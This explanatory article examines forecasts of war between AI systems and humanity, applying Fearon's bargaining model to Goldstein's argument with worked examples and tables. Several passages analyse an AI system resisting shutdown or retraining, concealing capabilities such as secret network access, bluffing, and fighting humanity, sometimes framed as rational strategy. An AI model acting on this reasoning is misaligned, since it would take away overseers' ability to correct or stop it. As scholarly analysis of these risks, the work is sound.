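# Comparative and Absolute Forecasts of AI-Related War and Catastrophic Harm

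## What comparative and absolute forecasts say

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) make two kinds of forecast about war and mass harm. An absolute forecast gives the probability of an event within a set period, such as a 2% chance of a war by 2035. A comparative forecast is a claim that an event is more or less likely in one situation than in another, called the baseline. It may also include an estimate of how much more or less likely the event is.

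In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein makes a comparative forecast. He applies a standard theory of why states fight to a future conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human ability. He argues that the usual causes of war would be unusually strong in such a conflict, because each side would struggle to judge the other's strength and to trust the other's promises. He concludes that the two are "relatively likely" to go to war, but he gives no probability, and none follows from the argument. As he points out, most conflicts do not end in war, so a conflict between AI systems and humanity could be far more likely to lead to war than an ordinary dispute between states and still end peacefully nearly every time. For example, if one in 500 serious disputes between states hypothetically led to war, Goldstein's comparison would hold whether the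 rate between AI systems and humanity was one in 100 or one in two.

Goldstein's comparison also assumes that AI systems already exist that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and have about as much power as people do. The probability of such a war by, say, 2060 is the probability that these systems exist by then multiplied by the probability of war if they do. His argument concerns only the second probability.

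### How much a comparison commits its author to

The weakest comparative forecast is a direction claim, which states only whether a probability goes up or down. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) are unusually open about making such claims in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a clash between great powers raise the risk of catastrophe as AI improves. They judge that more of these conflicts would be "likely" to raise the probability of a great-power war. They mean that the probability would probably rise, not that a great-power war is likely, and they warn that their wording expresses confidence about the direction of a change and not about its size. A rise from 1% to 1.01% would be enough to make their claim correct. Even the direction can be hard to establish. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga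 and Sjöström (2019) analyse a bargaining game in which the probability of conflict neither consistently rises nor consistently falls as conflict becomes more costly.

A forecaster who ranks several cases claims more than one who compares two. For example, Goldstein's remarks on shifts of power suggest that war is least likely when the balance of power is steady, more likely when it shifts gradually, and most likely when it shifts suddenly. But a ranking doesn't specify how much the likelihood differs between cases. The increase from a steady balance to a gradual shift might be trivial and the increase from a gradual shift to a sudden one enormous, or the reverse.

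Epidemiologists routinely use three measures of how much two probabilities differ. The risk ratio is the probability in one situation divided by the probability in the baseline. The risk difference is the first probability minus the baseline probability. The odds ratio is the odds in the first situation divided by the odds in the baseline, where an event with probability p has odds p/(1 − p).

If a development in AI raises the probability of a war from 1% to 3%, the risk ratio is 3 and the risk difference is 2 percentage points. The odds rise from 0.01/0.99 (about 0.0101) to 0.03/0.97 (about 0.0309), so the odds ratio is about 3.06.

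Now let the probability rise from 0.001% to 0.003%. The risk ratio is still 3, and "three times as likely" describes both cases correctly. For a decision they are far apart. If the war would cost 10 trillion dollars, the rise from 1% to 3% adds 200 billion dollars of expected loss, and the rise from 0.001% to 0.003% adds 200 million. A government that could cancel the increase for one billion dollars should pay in the 1% case and, on this arithmetic alone, keep its money in the other. (If the loss is large enough, even 0.002 percentage points will justify the expense, but nobody can work that out from the ratio.)

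A risk difference is a stronger claim than a risk ratio. A risk ratio of 3 implies only that the baseline probability is at most one third, since three times anything larger would exceed 100%. A difference of 2 percentage points implies that the probability in the riskier situation is at least 2%, which is part of an absolute forecast. Anyone who states both figures has made a complete absolute forecast, perhaps without meaning to, because the baseline equals the difference divided by one less than the ratio. In this example, the baseline is 2/(3 − 1), or 1%.

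Medical researchers ran into the same problem long ago. *What's the Risk*, a guide to these measures, compares a pair of risks of 0.1% and 0.2% with a pair of 45% and 90%. Both pairs have a risk ratio of 2, but the absolute difference is 0.1 percentage points in the first and 45 in the second. The odds ratios are about 2 and 11. Odds are p/(1 − p), so they are close to the probability p when an event is rare and much larger when it is common. A reader who takes the odds ratio of 11 to mean "eleven times as likely" therefore overstates the risk ratio by a factor of more than five. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials accordingly ask researchers to report relative and absolute measures together.

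Forecasters of AI risk sometimes publish both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The table shows the median expert's answers alongside the invented examples; the last three columns are calculated from the probabilities.

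| Case | Baseline | Other situation | Risk ratio | Risk difference (percentage points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented war, higher baseline | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 | 3.06 |
| Invented war, lower baseline | 0.001% | 0.003% | 3 | 0.002 | 3.00 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030, slow against rapid progress | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 | 12.6 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050, slow against rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 | 5.2 |
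| AI catastrophe by 2100, slow against rapid progress | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 | 5.4 |

The institute describes its result as a roughly five-fold increase, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100 but not the one for 2030. Rapid progress makes the greatest difference by 2030 if measured by risk ratio, but if measured by risk difference, its effect is smallest by 2030 and largest by 2100. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would be misled about when the danger is greatest.

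### Conditional forecasts and causal claims

The survey's figures are conditional forecasts. Each is the probability of an outcome assuming that AI progress is slow or rapid, usually written P(catastrophe | rapid progress) for the rapid case. A causal claim is about how likely catastrophe would be if somebody brought about rapid progress, which statisticians write as P(catastrophe | do(rapid progress)). The two probabilities can differ widely. If P(A|B) is 0.9, someone who observes B should expect A nine times in ten, but as *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out, we can't infer anything from this about the chances of A "if you do B".

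The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, illustrates the gap with a play-money market on nuclear war. Traders put the probability of a nuclear launch in combat in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. They put the overall probability of a launch at 6% and of a no-fly zone at 5%, so the probability of both was 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.9%. That leaves 5.1% for a launch without a no-fly zone. Dividing by the 95% chance of no such zone gives a launch probability of about 5.4% if NATO didn't declare one. By these estimates, a launch was 3.3 times as likely with a no-fly zone as without it.

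Dynomight thinks a no-fly zone would probably bring NATO and Russian aircraft into combat and the fighting would escalate, but the numbers do not establish this. The zone itself might change nothing, and its declaration might only reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive people who would go on to send tanks too. Aggressive leadership would then be a common cause of both the no-fly zone and the launch. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes the same structure in a market on whether a nuclear attack on the United States would follow the election of a particular president. If the survival of a hostile foreign leader affects both the vote and the attack, the market's conditional price is the wrong number for a voter to use.

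Rapid AI progress and war could easily share a cause, such as rivalry between two great powers. Suppose this rivalry is equally likely to be intense or mild, and that AI has no effect on war. Under intense rivalry, the two governments spend heavily on AI, so the probability of rapid progress is 80%, and the probability of war is 4%. Under mild rivalry, the figures are 20% and 1%. If progress turns out to be rapid, the probability that rivalry is intense rises to 80%, which makes the probability of war 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1%, or 3.4%. If progress is slow, the same calculation gives 1.6%. War is therefore more than twice as likely given rapid progress, even though a treaty to slow AI down would not make war less likely.

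It is hard to say how much this affects the 2026 survey. In their written reasons, the forecasters said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, so at least part of the gap between 2% and 10% probably reflects what they think AI progress causes. The institute claims only to "partially identify" the additional risk, which seems appropriate. Dynomight's surest remedy is to choose the condition at random, which no one can do with the pace of AI.

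### Three outcomes

A forecast of "AI and war" may concern any of three outcomes, and evidence about one often says little about another.

AI may affect wars between states. *Promise or Peril?* (McCauley 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, treats AI as something that could change how leaders think about war, prepare for it and decide to begin it. Forecasters of war can at least consult a long record of earlier wars, but comparative claims about AI's effect on war tend to be heavily conditional. *AI prediction services and risks of war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers AI that improves military prediction for great powers but not for small ones. It concludes that war would become less likely between a great power and a small one, and that little would change between two great powers. This conclusion covers only one mechanism, each side's private information about its own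 strength, and holds everything else constant. Another mechanism could outweigh this one and reverse the predicted effect.

The outcome in Goldstein's paper is a war between AI systems and humanity, which has no precedent. He defines war broadly, as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight for some goal. An uprising of AI systems inside a weak state would count, as would a war between governments. Bargaining theory may predict a breakdown between humans and AI that stops short of war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) also models the relationship as a bargain, but there disagreement "does not need to be a war". Showing that bargains with AI are fragile is therefore not enough to establish that war is likely.

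AI may also cause catastrophic harm without war, through misuse or failure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and then how that risk would change if large language models reached certain capabilities. The theory of war may be no help in forecasting such harm. When Goldstein posted the introduction to his paper on LessWrong as *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, one reader replied that he had always pictured AI doom as something like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. If he is right, the causes of failed bargains don't affect how likely the disaster is.

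The three outcomes overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some futures twice. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, mention that the United States and China might stumble into nuclear conflict over an AI race before anyone has built a powerful AI. That would be a war between states, but a forecaster might well also count it as an AI-related catastrophe. Kempkey and colleagues warn of a similar overlap among their own pathways to disaster, several of which depend on the same spread of AI capabilities.

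### Whether forecasters should give a number

One position in this debate is that theory supports only comparative claims. A theory of conflict identifies conditions that make war more likely, but those conditions don't give a probability of war. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) takes a related view of marginal risk, the risk that an AI model adds to a stated baseline. It notes that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data, but that a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Disagreement between absolute forecasts lends this some support. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, domain experts worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by a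 sceptical group made up mostly of forecasters with outstanding records.

The opposing position is that decisions need absolute numbers, so forecasters should give them, however rough. Rules for managing risk often set a threshold, and a comparative forecast can't show whether a risk exceeds it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a probability that high is "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks and would normally require mitigation. Cappelen and colleagues also defend absolute numbers. They break the risk into stages and estimate each in turn. They accept that the result is in principle an upper bound, because they may have missed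 some way for humanity to survive, but they doubt that they have missed much. Goldstein, one of those colleagues, thus helps to defend figures for AI catastrophe in general, though he offers none for a war with AI.

His two positions can both be true. Theory may yield only comparisons even though decisions still require probabilities, which would then have to come from another source, such as the frequency of past wars or the judgment of forecasters. It is still disputed whether those sources are good enough for events this rare. Scoring rules evaluate forecasts by comparing them with what happens, and there may be almost nothing to compare them with.

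## The bargaining model of war applied to AI and humanity

Goldstein's comparison rests on the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why states fight even though fighting harms both sides. The best-known version of the model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon argued that if both sides know war will destroy part of what they are disputing, both would do better to agree in advance on roughly the division that war would produce. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing, not only that they want something and expect to win it.

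### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute resources of total size 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d of the resources, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes what remains. A's expected return from war is then p(1 − d), and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d).

They could instead agree that A gets x and B gets 1 − x. A accepts any x of at least p(1 − d). B accepts as long as 1 − x is at least (1 − p)(1 − d), which means that x can be at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both accept:

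p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If A has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5) and war would destroy a fifth of the pot (d = 0.2), the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. A stronger A can expect a larger share, but the width of the range is d for any value of p, so the room for agreement depends only on how destructive the war would be.

Fearon himself gives each side a separate cost of war, c_A and c_B, so his range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. In his example, two parties can divide $100 or each pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each of them with more than $30. The version with a destroyed share d is Goldstein's, and it is the same model with c_A = pd and c_B = (1 − p)d. (The preprint of Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's return from war and not the most that B would let A have.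 With the numbers above, that would shrink the range to the single point 0.4.)

The result requires that the parties can divide what they are fighting over, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that both lose something by fighting. Fearon thinks these assumptions are mild. On the first, princes used to buy and sell territory, and Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. If the assumptions hold, there is always a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to war, and Fearon finds only two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach it. They may have private information and an incentive to mislead each other about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

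### Disagreement about who would win

Let p_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and p_B be B's estimate of A's chance. A now demands at least p_A(1 − d), and B will concede at most 1 − (1 − p_B)(1 − d). No agreement is possible if the demand exceeds the concession, which simplifies to

p_A − p_B > d/(1 − d)

If war destroys a fifth of the pot, A and B can settle as long as A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by no more than 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. If B puts A's chance at 50%, they can settle when A puts it at 70%, but not when A puts it at 80%.

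Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Their estimates of Russia's chances differed by nearly 50 percentage points. In this model, a gap that large makes war unavoidable unless the war would destroy about a third or more of what is at stake. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them this, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan.

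Goldstein expects larger disagreements between AI systems and humanity, mainly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Benchmark scores don't translate into odds of victory. Much of the fighting might take place over computer networks, against an opponent that makes decisions in nanoseconds and that biological and chemical weapons may not harm. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, whereas human enemies have often fought before over the same territory. AI systems also develop their own strategies during training, so people have little insight into how they would pursue their goals. They often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions.

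These points show that the outcome would be uncertain, but not that the two sides would disagree about the odds. If both sides think each has an even chance of winning, p_A equals p_B and the whole bargaining range remains. Goldstein acknowledges this and offers three reasons to expect the estimates to differ. AI systems and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may be overconfident, because many of them can't imagine AI as anything but a docile tool. And both sides have a motive to bluff, and bluffing may have more effect when nobody knows how strong the AI systems are.

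Of Goldstein's reasons, only bluffing fits Fearon's model. Fearon adopts the standard assumption that fully rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate, so the complexity of the world cannot make them disagree. Overconfidence is a failure of rationality, and Goldstein says he assumes both sides act more or less rationally. He could drop that assumption without much harm, since overconfidence may be the most believable of his reasons. But human leaders have been overconfident about human enemies too. To show that the problem would be worse with AI, Goldstein would need some evidence of how far apart the two sides' estimates would be, and nobody can collect it before the AI systems exist.

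The motive to conceal strength carries over well to AI. If an AI system had found a secret way into a military network, it could not prove this without allowing engineers to fix the vulnerability, and its claim would not be very convincing without proof, much as Japan's would not have been.

Two sides that agree completely about p may still go to war, because one may not know how much the other minds the costs of fighting. Suppose humanity makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand to an AI system, and each has an even chance of winning a war. In Fearon's notation, humanity's cost of war is 0.1, and the AI system's cost is either 0.05 or 0.25, with equal probability. Humanity can demand 0.55, which the AI system will accept in either case, or 0.75, which it will accept only if its cost is high. The larger demand gives humanity 0.75 half the time and a war worth 0.4 the other half. That averages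 0.575, which is more than 0.55, so a rational humanity makes the larger demand and runs a 50% risk of war.

This 50% probability of war is just the chance, assumed in the example, that the AI system has the low cost. Oddly, if that chance rises above about 57%, the risk of war falls to zero, because the safe demand becomes the better choice. Goldstein's discussion of information failures covers only the odds of victory, though an AI system's willingness to bear losses seems just as hard to estimate.

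### Shifts of power

War can also occur when both sides know everything relevant, if one of them is growing stronger. In a two-round model, the sides bargain over a pot worth 1 in each round. A is the declining side, and its chance of winning a war falls from p₁ in round one to p₂ in round two. If they fight in round one, the winner takes both pots, and the war destroys a share d of each. A's expected payoff from fighting in round one is therefore 2p₁(1 − d).

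If A keeps the peace in round one, the most that B can give it is the whole of the first pot, which is worth 1. In round two B is stronger and will offer A only enough to prevent a war, which is p₂(1 − d). B might like to promise more, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. A therefore fights in round one if

2p₁(1 − d) > 1 + p₂(1 − d)

With d = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.8, the left side is 1.28 and the right side is 1 + 0.8p₂, so A fights if p₂ is below 0.35. As Fearon points out, A fights because of the peace it would otherwise have to accept in round two, even if it does not fear an attack then.

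The table shows how both conditions for war change with the share that war destroys. The second column assumes an even chance of winning, and the last assumes that A's chance in round one is 80%.

| Share destroyed | Bargaining range (A's share) | Gap between estimates that causes war | A fights in round one if its later chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.475 to 0.525 | more than 5.3 points | 55% |
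| 20% | 0.4 to 0.6 | more than 25 points | 35% |
| 40% | 0.3 to 0.7 | more than 66.7 points | never |
| 80% | 0.1 to 0.9 | none is large enough | never |

The 35% threshold also assumes that A values the second pot as much as the first, that a war in round one damages both pots, and that B makes the final offer in round two. If A could instead get the most that B would concede in round two, it would fight in round one only if p₂ were below 0.10. If a war in round one damaged only the first pot, A would fight if p₂ were below 0.55.

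The number of rounds matters even more. In Fearon's version the rounds go on forever, and each counts for a fraction δ of the one before. If q₁ and q₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the declining side's cost of war, the declining side attacks when

δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)²

If δ is 0.9, the whole series of pots is worth 10. If c is 2, a fifth of that, a rise in the rival's chance from 20% to 25% is enough to cause a war. In the two-round version with d = 0.2, the rival's chance would have to rise from 20% to more than 65%. Both versions imply that larger shifts are more dangerous, but the size of the shift needed to cause a war differs greatly between them.

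Goldstein thinks that AI would produce unusually large and sudden shifts in power. Scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to the data and computing power used to train it, suggest steady improvement for as long as companies keep investing. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. AI systems may also speed up AI research, so each improvement could bring the next one sooner. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts among states "exceedingly rare". If AI capabilities grow as Goldstein expects, this contrast with states is probably the best-supported part of his comparison.

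Still, the model depends on the chance of winning a war, and Goldstein's evidence is about accuracy and test scores. He himself argues, when discussing information, that nobody can convert scores into odds of victory. The odds also depend on the resources people have. A government that controls its own advanced AI systems grows stronger as the technology improves, so rapid progress doesn't necessarily favour AI systems that oppose humanity.

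He adds that the most important bargains between humans and AI might themselves shift power. An AI system would become stronger if humanity allowed it to improve itself, and weaker if it accepted an off-switch. He compares this with the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive advantage, and he sees no obvious compromise. AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, a textbook chapter, lists disputes over things that cannot be divided as a separate cause of conflict between AI systems and people, but Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. That seems right for the off-switch, because the two sides could draw lots over whether to install it, but this would work only if the loser honoured the result.

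Fearon's analysis offers a way to avoid war that Goldstein passes over too quickly. A rising state may want to limit its own growth to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. In the two-round example, humanity starts with an 80% chance of winning and keeps the peace as long as its later chance is at least 35%, so an AI system could grow much stronger without provoking a war. If it stopped exactly at that limit, it would get 0.72 over the two rounds, compared with 0.32 from fighting in round one. Limited self-improvement is therefore a possible compromise in the model, but in practice it would depend on whether people could check that the AI system had stopped.

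### Missing focal points

Goldstein's remaining cause of war concerns focal points, which are obvious limits that enemies can settle on without discussing them, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such limits help keep wars from becoming total, and that they work best if both sides have something similar to lose. A country may spare its enemy's cities to protect its own. AI systems might have no cities, civilians or territory, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

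Goldstein illustrates the problem with a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if it expects the other to. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Fearon doubts that a stag hunt explains much about war between states, since two governments could presumably resolve it by talking. Goldstein would reply that AI systems and people lack the shared conventions that make this easy.

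But the argument, as Goldstein says when he introduces it, is about how a war would escalate. In the bargaining model, missing focal points may make wars more destructive but less likely to start. His payoffs imply that a limited war destroys 20% of the pot and a total war destroys 80%. If both sides expect total war, the bargaining range widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and no disagreement about who would win can close it. War could become more likely if a side hoped to win by launching a total war before its opponent responded in kind, but that would be an advantage of surprise, which would need a separate argument.

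### Whether the argument supports "a significant chance"

Some of the phrases Goldstein uses to state his conclusion are comparative. Besides "relatively likely", he writes of an "unusually high chance" that the two sides will disagree about who would win, and of a "heightened chance of war". Other phrases seem to describe the probability itself. He opens his discussion of the causes of war with the claim that "there is a significant chance that AI and humanity will go to war", and elsewhere he writes of a "substantial risk" that the usual causes of peace will be absent.

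The argument supports the comparative phrases much better than the absolute ones. Suppose, for illustration, that war starts when one side's estimate of its chances exceeds the other side's by more than 25 points, and that the gap follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Suppose also that gaps between AI systems and humanity are typically twice as large as those between states. If the standard deviation is 5 points for states and 10 for AI and humanity, the probability of war between AI and humanity is about 0.6%. If the standard deviations are 12.5 and 25 points, it is about 16%. Goldstein's reasons for expecting larger disagreements apply equally to both cases, and the paper gives no other reason to prefer one.

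"Significant" might only mean large enough to worry about, and a 1% chance of a war that could kill a large part of humanity would surely qualify. But the paper gives no reason to believe the chance is 1% rather than 0.001%. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a similar jump about states. It uses Fearon's two obstacles to agreement to analyze a race for superintelligence, and infers a "significant risk" of pre-emptive war. Identifying an obstacle to agreement is not enough to support that inference, particularly if Gartzke is right to argue in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient.

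Many of Goldstein's recommendations can be justified with comparative forecasts alone. If better measurement of AI capabilities narrows the gap between the two sides' estimates, it makes war less likely, whatever the initial probability. A cap on AI progress also makes war less likely, by limiting shifts of power. His more drastic proposals are harder to assess without an absolute forecast. For example, he suggests giving AI systems a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. Few governments would agree to this without knowing how much it would reduce the risk.

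### Three objections to the set-up

Some readers of Goldstein's paper doubt that there would be one AI side and one human side. He replies that AI systems could gradually learn to act together, starting with labour strikes against the companies that employ them and moving on to shared research, mutual protection and eventually taxes. He adds that they would not need a government, because they could fight a civil war within an existing state. He also argues that a single powerful system or a swarm of identical copies could fight without any political organisation.

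This shows that AI systems could fight together, but a peace agreement also requires someone who can make the other AI systems keep it. A divided AI side would probably be weaker in war and less reliable in a bargain, so it is unclear whether division makes war more or less likely. The reply also does not address divisions among humans. Some governments might side with AI systems against their rivals, which would not really be a war between AI and humanity.

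Another objection is that AI may become too powerful to need to bargain with humanity. Goldstein accepts that the model would then be useless, since people who step on an anthill are not negotiating with the ants. He limits his paper to AI systems of roughly human power, which he describes as a wide middle range. One critic disputes that the range is wide, and Goldstein's own argument about shifts of power partly supports the critic, because AI systems may pass through it quickly if they can improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Goldstein could answer that a declining side has to fight before it falls too far behind, so a preventive war would come during that period, however short. This is reasonable, but it assumes humanity would recognise the danger in time and be able to act on it.

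The objection that nobody can bargain with AI, any more than with a hurricane, can mean different things. If it means that AI won't have goals or respond to offers, it concerns systems outside the scope of Goldstein's paper. His comparison could be correct for strategic AI systems even if most of the danger came from other kinds. If it means that AI systems won't hold formal talks, it relies on too narrow a definition of bargaining. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, follows Schelling in using the word for "any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources". Two sides can bargain by making threats and concessions without signing an agreement.

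Opposed goals do not remove the bargaining range, contrary to a third version, which holds that the goals of AI systems and humans may be too opposed for any deal. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay about bargaining by AI systems, notes that even rational agents with mutually exclusive goals would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a destructive fight. The exception, which the essay considers rather contrived, is an agent that values its opponent's losses for their own sake, because the destruction caused by war is then no longer bad for both sides.

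People might also refuse to bargain. Goldstein suggests that those who regard AI as a tool will in effect put humanity's chance of victory at 100%. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, this would rule out a settlement whenever the AI system puts humanity's chance below 75%. But DiGiovanni, writing about bargains between AI systems, thinks advanced systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. If they could make such commitments to people too, the commitment problem, one of Goldstein's two main obstacles to a bargain, would be weaker with AI than between states.

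### Conflict as the default

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) analyze conflict between humanity and AI without comparing AI systems to human enemies. They model the two as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. They attribute the problem to current law, which treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. If a system shares 40% of its company's goals, the company would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to shut the first system down or retrain it. The system has a reason to resist, since either would stop it from achieving its own goals, and its resistance gives governments a reason to intervene.

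In a prisoner's dilemma, rational players attack with certainty. *AI Rights for Human Safety* therefore describes large-scale conflict as "the default", and the only uncertainty is whether the game fits the real situation. The published article seems more cautious about this than the 2024 draft. The draft's abstract states that humans and AI systems "will be trapped" in the dilemma, while the article has "will likely be trapped". The article does quote a probability, about 19%, but this comes from a survey of AI researchers and is the probability of human extinction or a similar disaster after people lose control of AI, not the probability that the prisoner's dilemma is the right model.

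Fearon discusses a game of this kind, in which two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back. He shows that no peaceful division is safe if the advantage of striking first is greater than the combined costs of war. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and whichever side strikes first wins 70% of the time. Striking first then raises a side's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, or 0.4, which exceeds the combined cost of 0.2, so under any division at least one side will be tempted to attack. Fearon doubts that states are often in this position. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first in 1914, but even they had already lived in peace for years with the same weapons. An AI system facing shutdown might have a stronger reason to move first than any of those governments did, but Salib and Goldstein's conclusion holds only if it does.

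One proposed remedy is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Punishment alone would not deter a system that already expects its owner to switch it off. A right not to be shut down would be hard to trust, because people could withdraw it later, and any gain it gave AI systems would mean a roughly equal loss for humans. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would also be worthless, because a breach would leave nobody to sue. By contrast, if people trade computing power for, say, a cure for a cancer developed by AI systems, both sides gain, and each can expect to gain again as long as the other survives.

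In the bargaining model, trade of this kind raises the cost of war and so widens the bargaining range. But repeating the exchange is not enough to secure peace. Fearon points out that his gunslingers cannot rely on future rewards and punishments, because the loser of a surprise attack does not survive to retaliate. Trade brings peace only if its future value to each side exceeds what that side could gain by seizing everything now. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could keep a comparative advantage, so AI systems would still hire people for some tasks to spend their own time on more valuable ones. That gives human labour some value, but perhaps less than the land and energy that a powerful AI system could take. Their analysis therefore best supports the claim that conflict is less likely if AI systems have these rights than if they don't, provided that both sides have enough to sell.

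Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an advanced AI system could come to see humanity as a threat to its existence, and that all-out war could follow if each side were vulnerable to the other. This argument establishes only that such a war is possible. He also makes a more provocative claim about safety research, that trying to keep such a system under control might bring about the catastrophe that control is supposed to prevent.

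The two-round model suggests that the timing of an off-switch matters. The switch reduces the AI system's future chance of winning, so the system is the declining side before the switch is in place. With d = 0.2, the system has a reason to fight only if its present chance of winning is above 62.5%. Otherwise, war is worth no more to it than the first pot, even if it faces certain defeat later. People could then install the switch safely while the system was weak, though they would have to compensate it generously in the meantime. With ten rounds instead of two, the threshold drops to 12.5%, and Totschnig's worry applies to much weaker systems.

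## Why theories of conflict give a direction more often than a probability

The bargaining model states exact conditions for war, such as a gap of more than 0.25 between the two sides' estimates of one side's chance of winning, when war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. The probability of war depends on how often the gap is that large, which the model does not specify.

### The unknown starting level

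Suppose again that the gap follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Each row of the table doubles the gap's standard deviation, or spread, and gives the probability that the gap exceeds 0.25. The numbers are illustrative.

| Spread in the baseline | Doubled spread | Probability of war in the baseline | Probability after doubling | Risk ratio | Risk difference (percentage points) |
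|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00003% | 0.6% | about 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 10.6% | 17 | 9.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 10.6% | 26.6% | 2.5 | 16.0 |

War becomes more likely in every row, but how much more likely depends almost entirely on the starting level. Even if somebody proved that AI systems and people would disagree exactly twice as much as states do, war between them could be 2.5 times or thousands of times as likely as war between states.

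The result also depends on how much war would destroy. If it would destroy only a tenth of the pot, a gap of 0.11 is enough to cause war, and doubling the spread from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the probability from about 13% to 29%. The risk ratio is then 2.2, compared with 17 for the same doubling before.

Even the direction depends on an assumption about the centre of the distribution. If both sides are usually overconfident, so that the average gap is 0.30, doubling the spread from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the probability of war from 69% to 60%, because more disputes fall below the threshold. This assumption is unrealistic for states, because most of their disputes would end in war. But there is no record of disputes between AI systems and humanity, and Goldstein expects people to be overconfident about AI. If they were overconfident enough, greater uncertainty would slightly reduce a very high risk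 of war.

### Gartzke's argument that wars are unpredictable

Erik Gartzke argued in 1999 that more data on how states judge each other could never let us predict which disputes will end in war. The title of his article, *War Is in the Error Term*, refers to the part of a statistical model that covers what its variables don't explain.

Gartzke starts from the reservation price, the least that a state will accept instead of fighting. War happens when a state underestimates its opponent's reservation price and offers too little. To predict war, a researcher would need a factor that distinguishes the states that make this mistake. If leaders know about the factor, they will allow for it. A government that knew it tended to underrate small island states, for example, would make them better offers, and the tendency would stop causing wars. If leaders don't know about the factor, he says, it can't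 have influenced their decisions. That leaves only chance, which is particular to each case. He compares this with the stock market, where prices already reflect what investors know and only surprises move them.

Researchers can identify many pairs of states that will almost certainly stay at peace, because the two states have no quarrel or no means of fighting. They can also say that war is less likely between states that have good ways of showing their resolve. But Gartzke thought that predictions of which pairs would fight, among those that really might, could hardly beat a coin toss. Case studies don't help much either. If uncertainty causes war, it must also be present in many disputes that end peacefully, so the outcome of a single dispute neither confirms nor refutes the theory.

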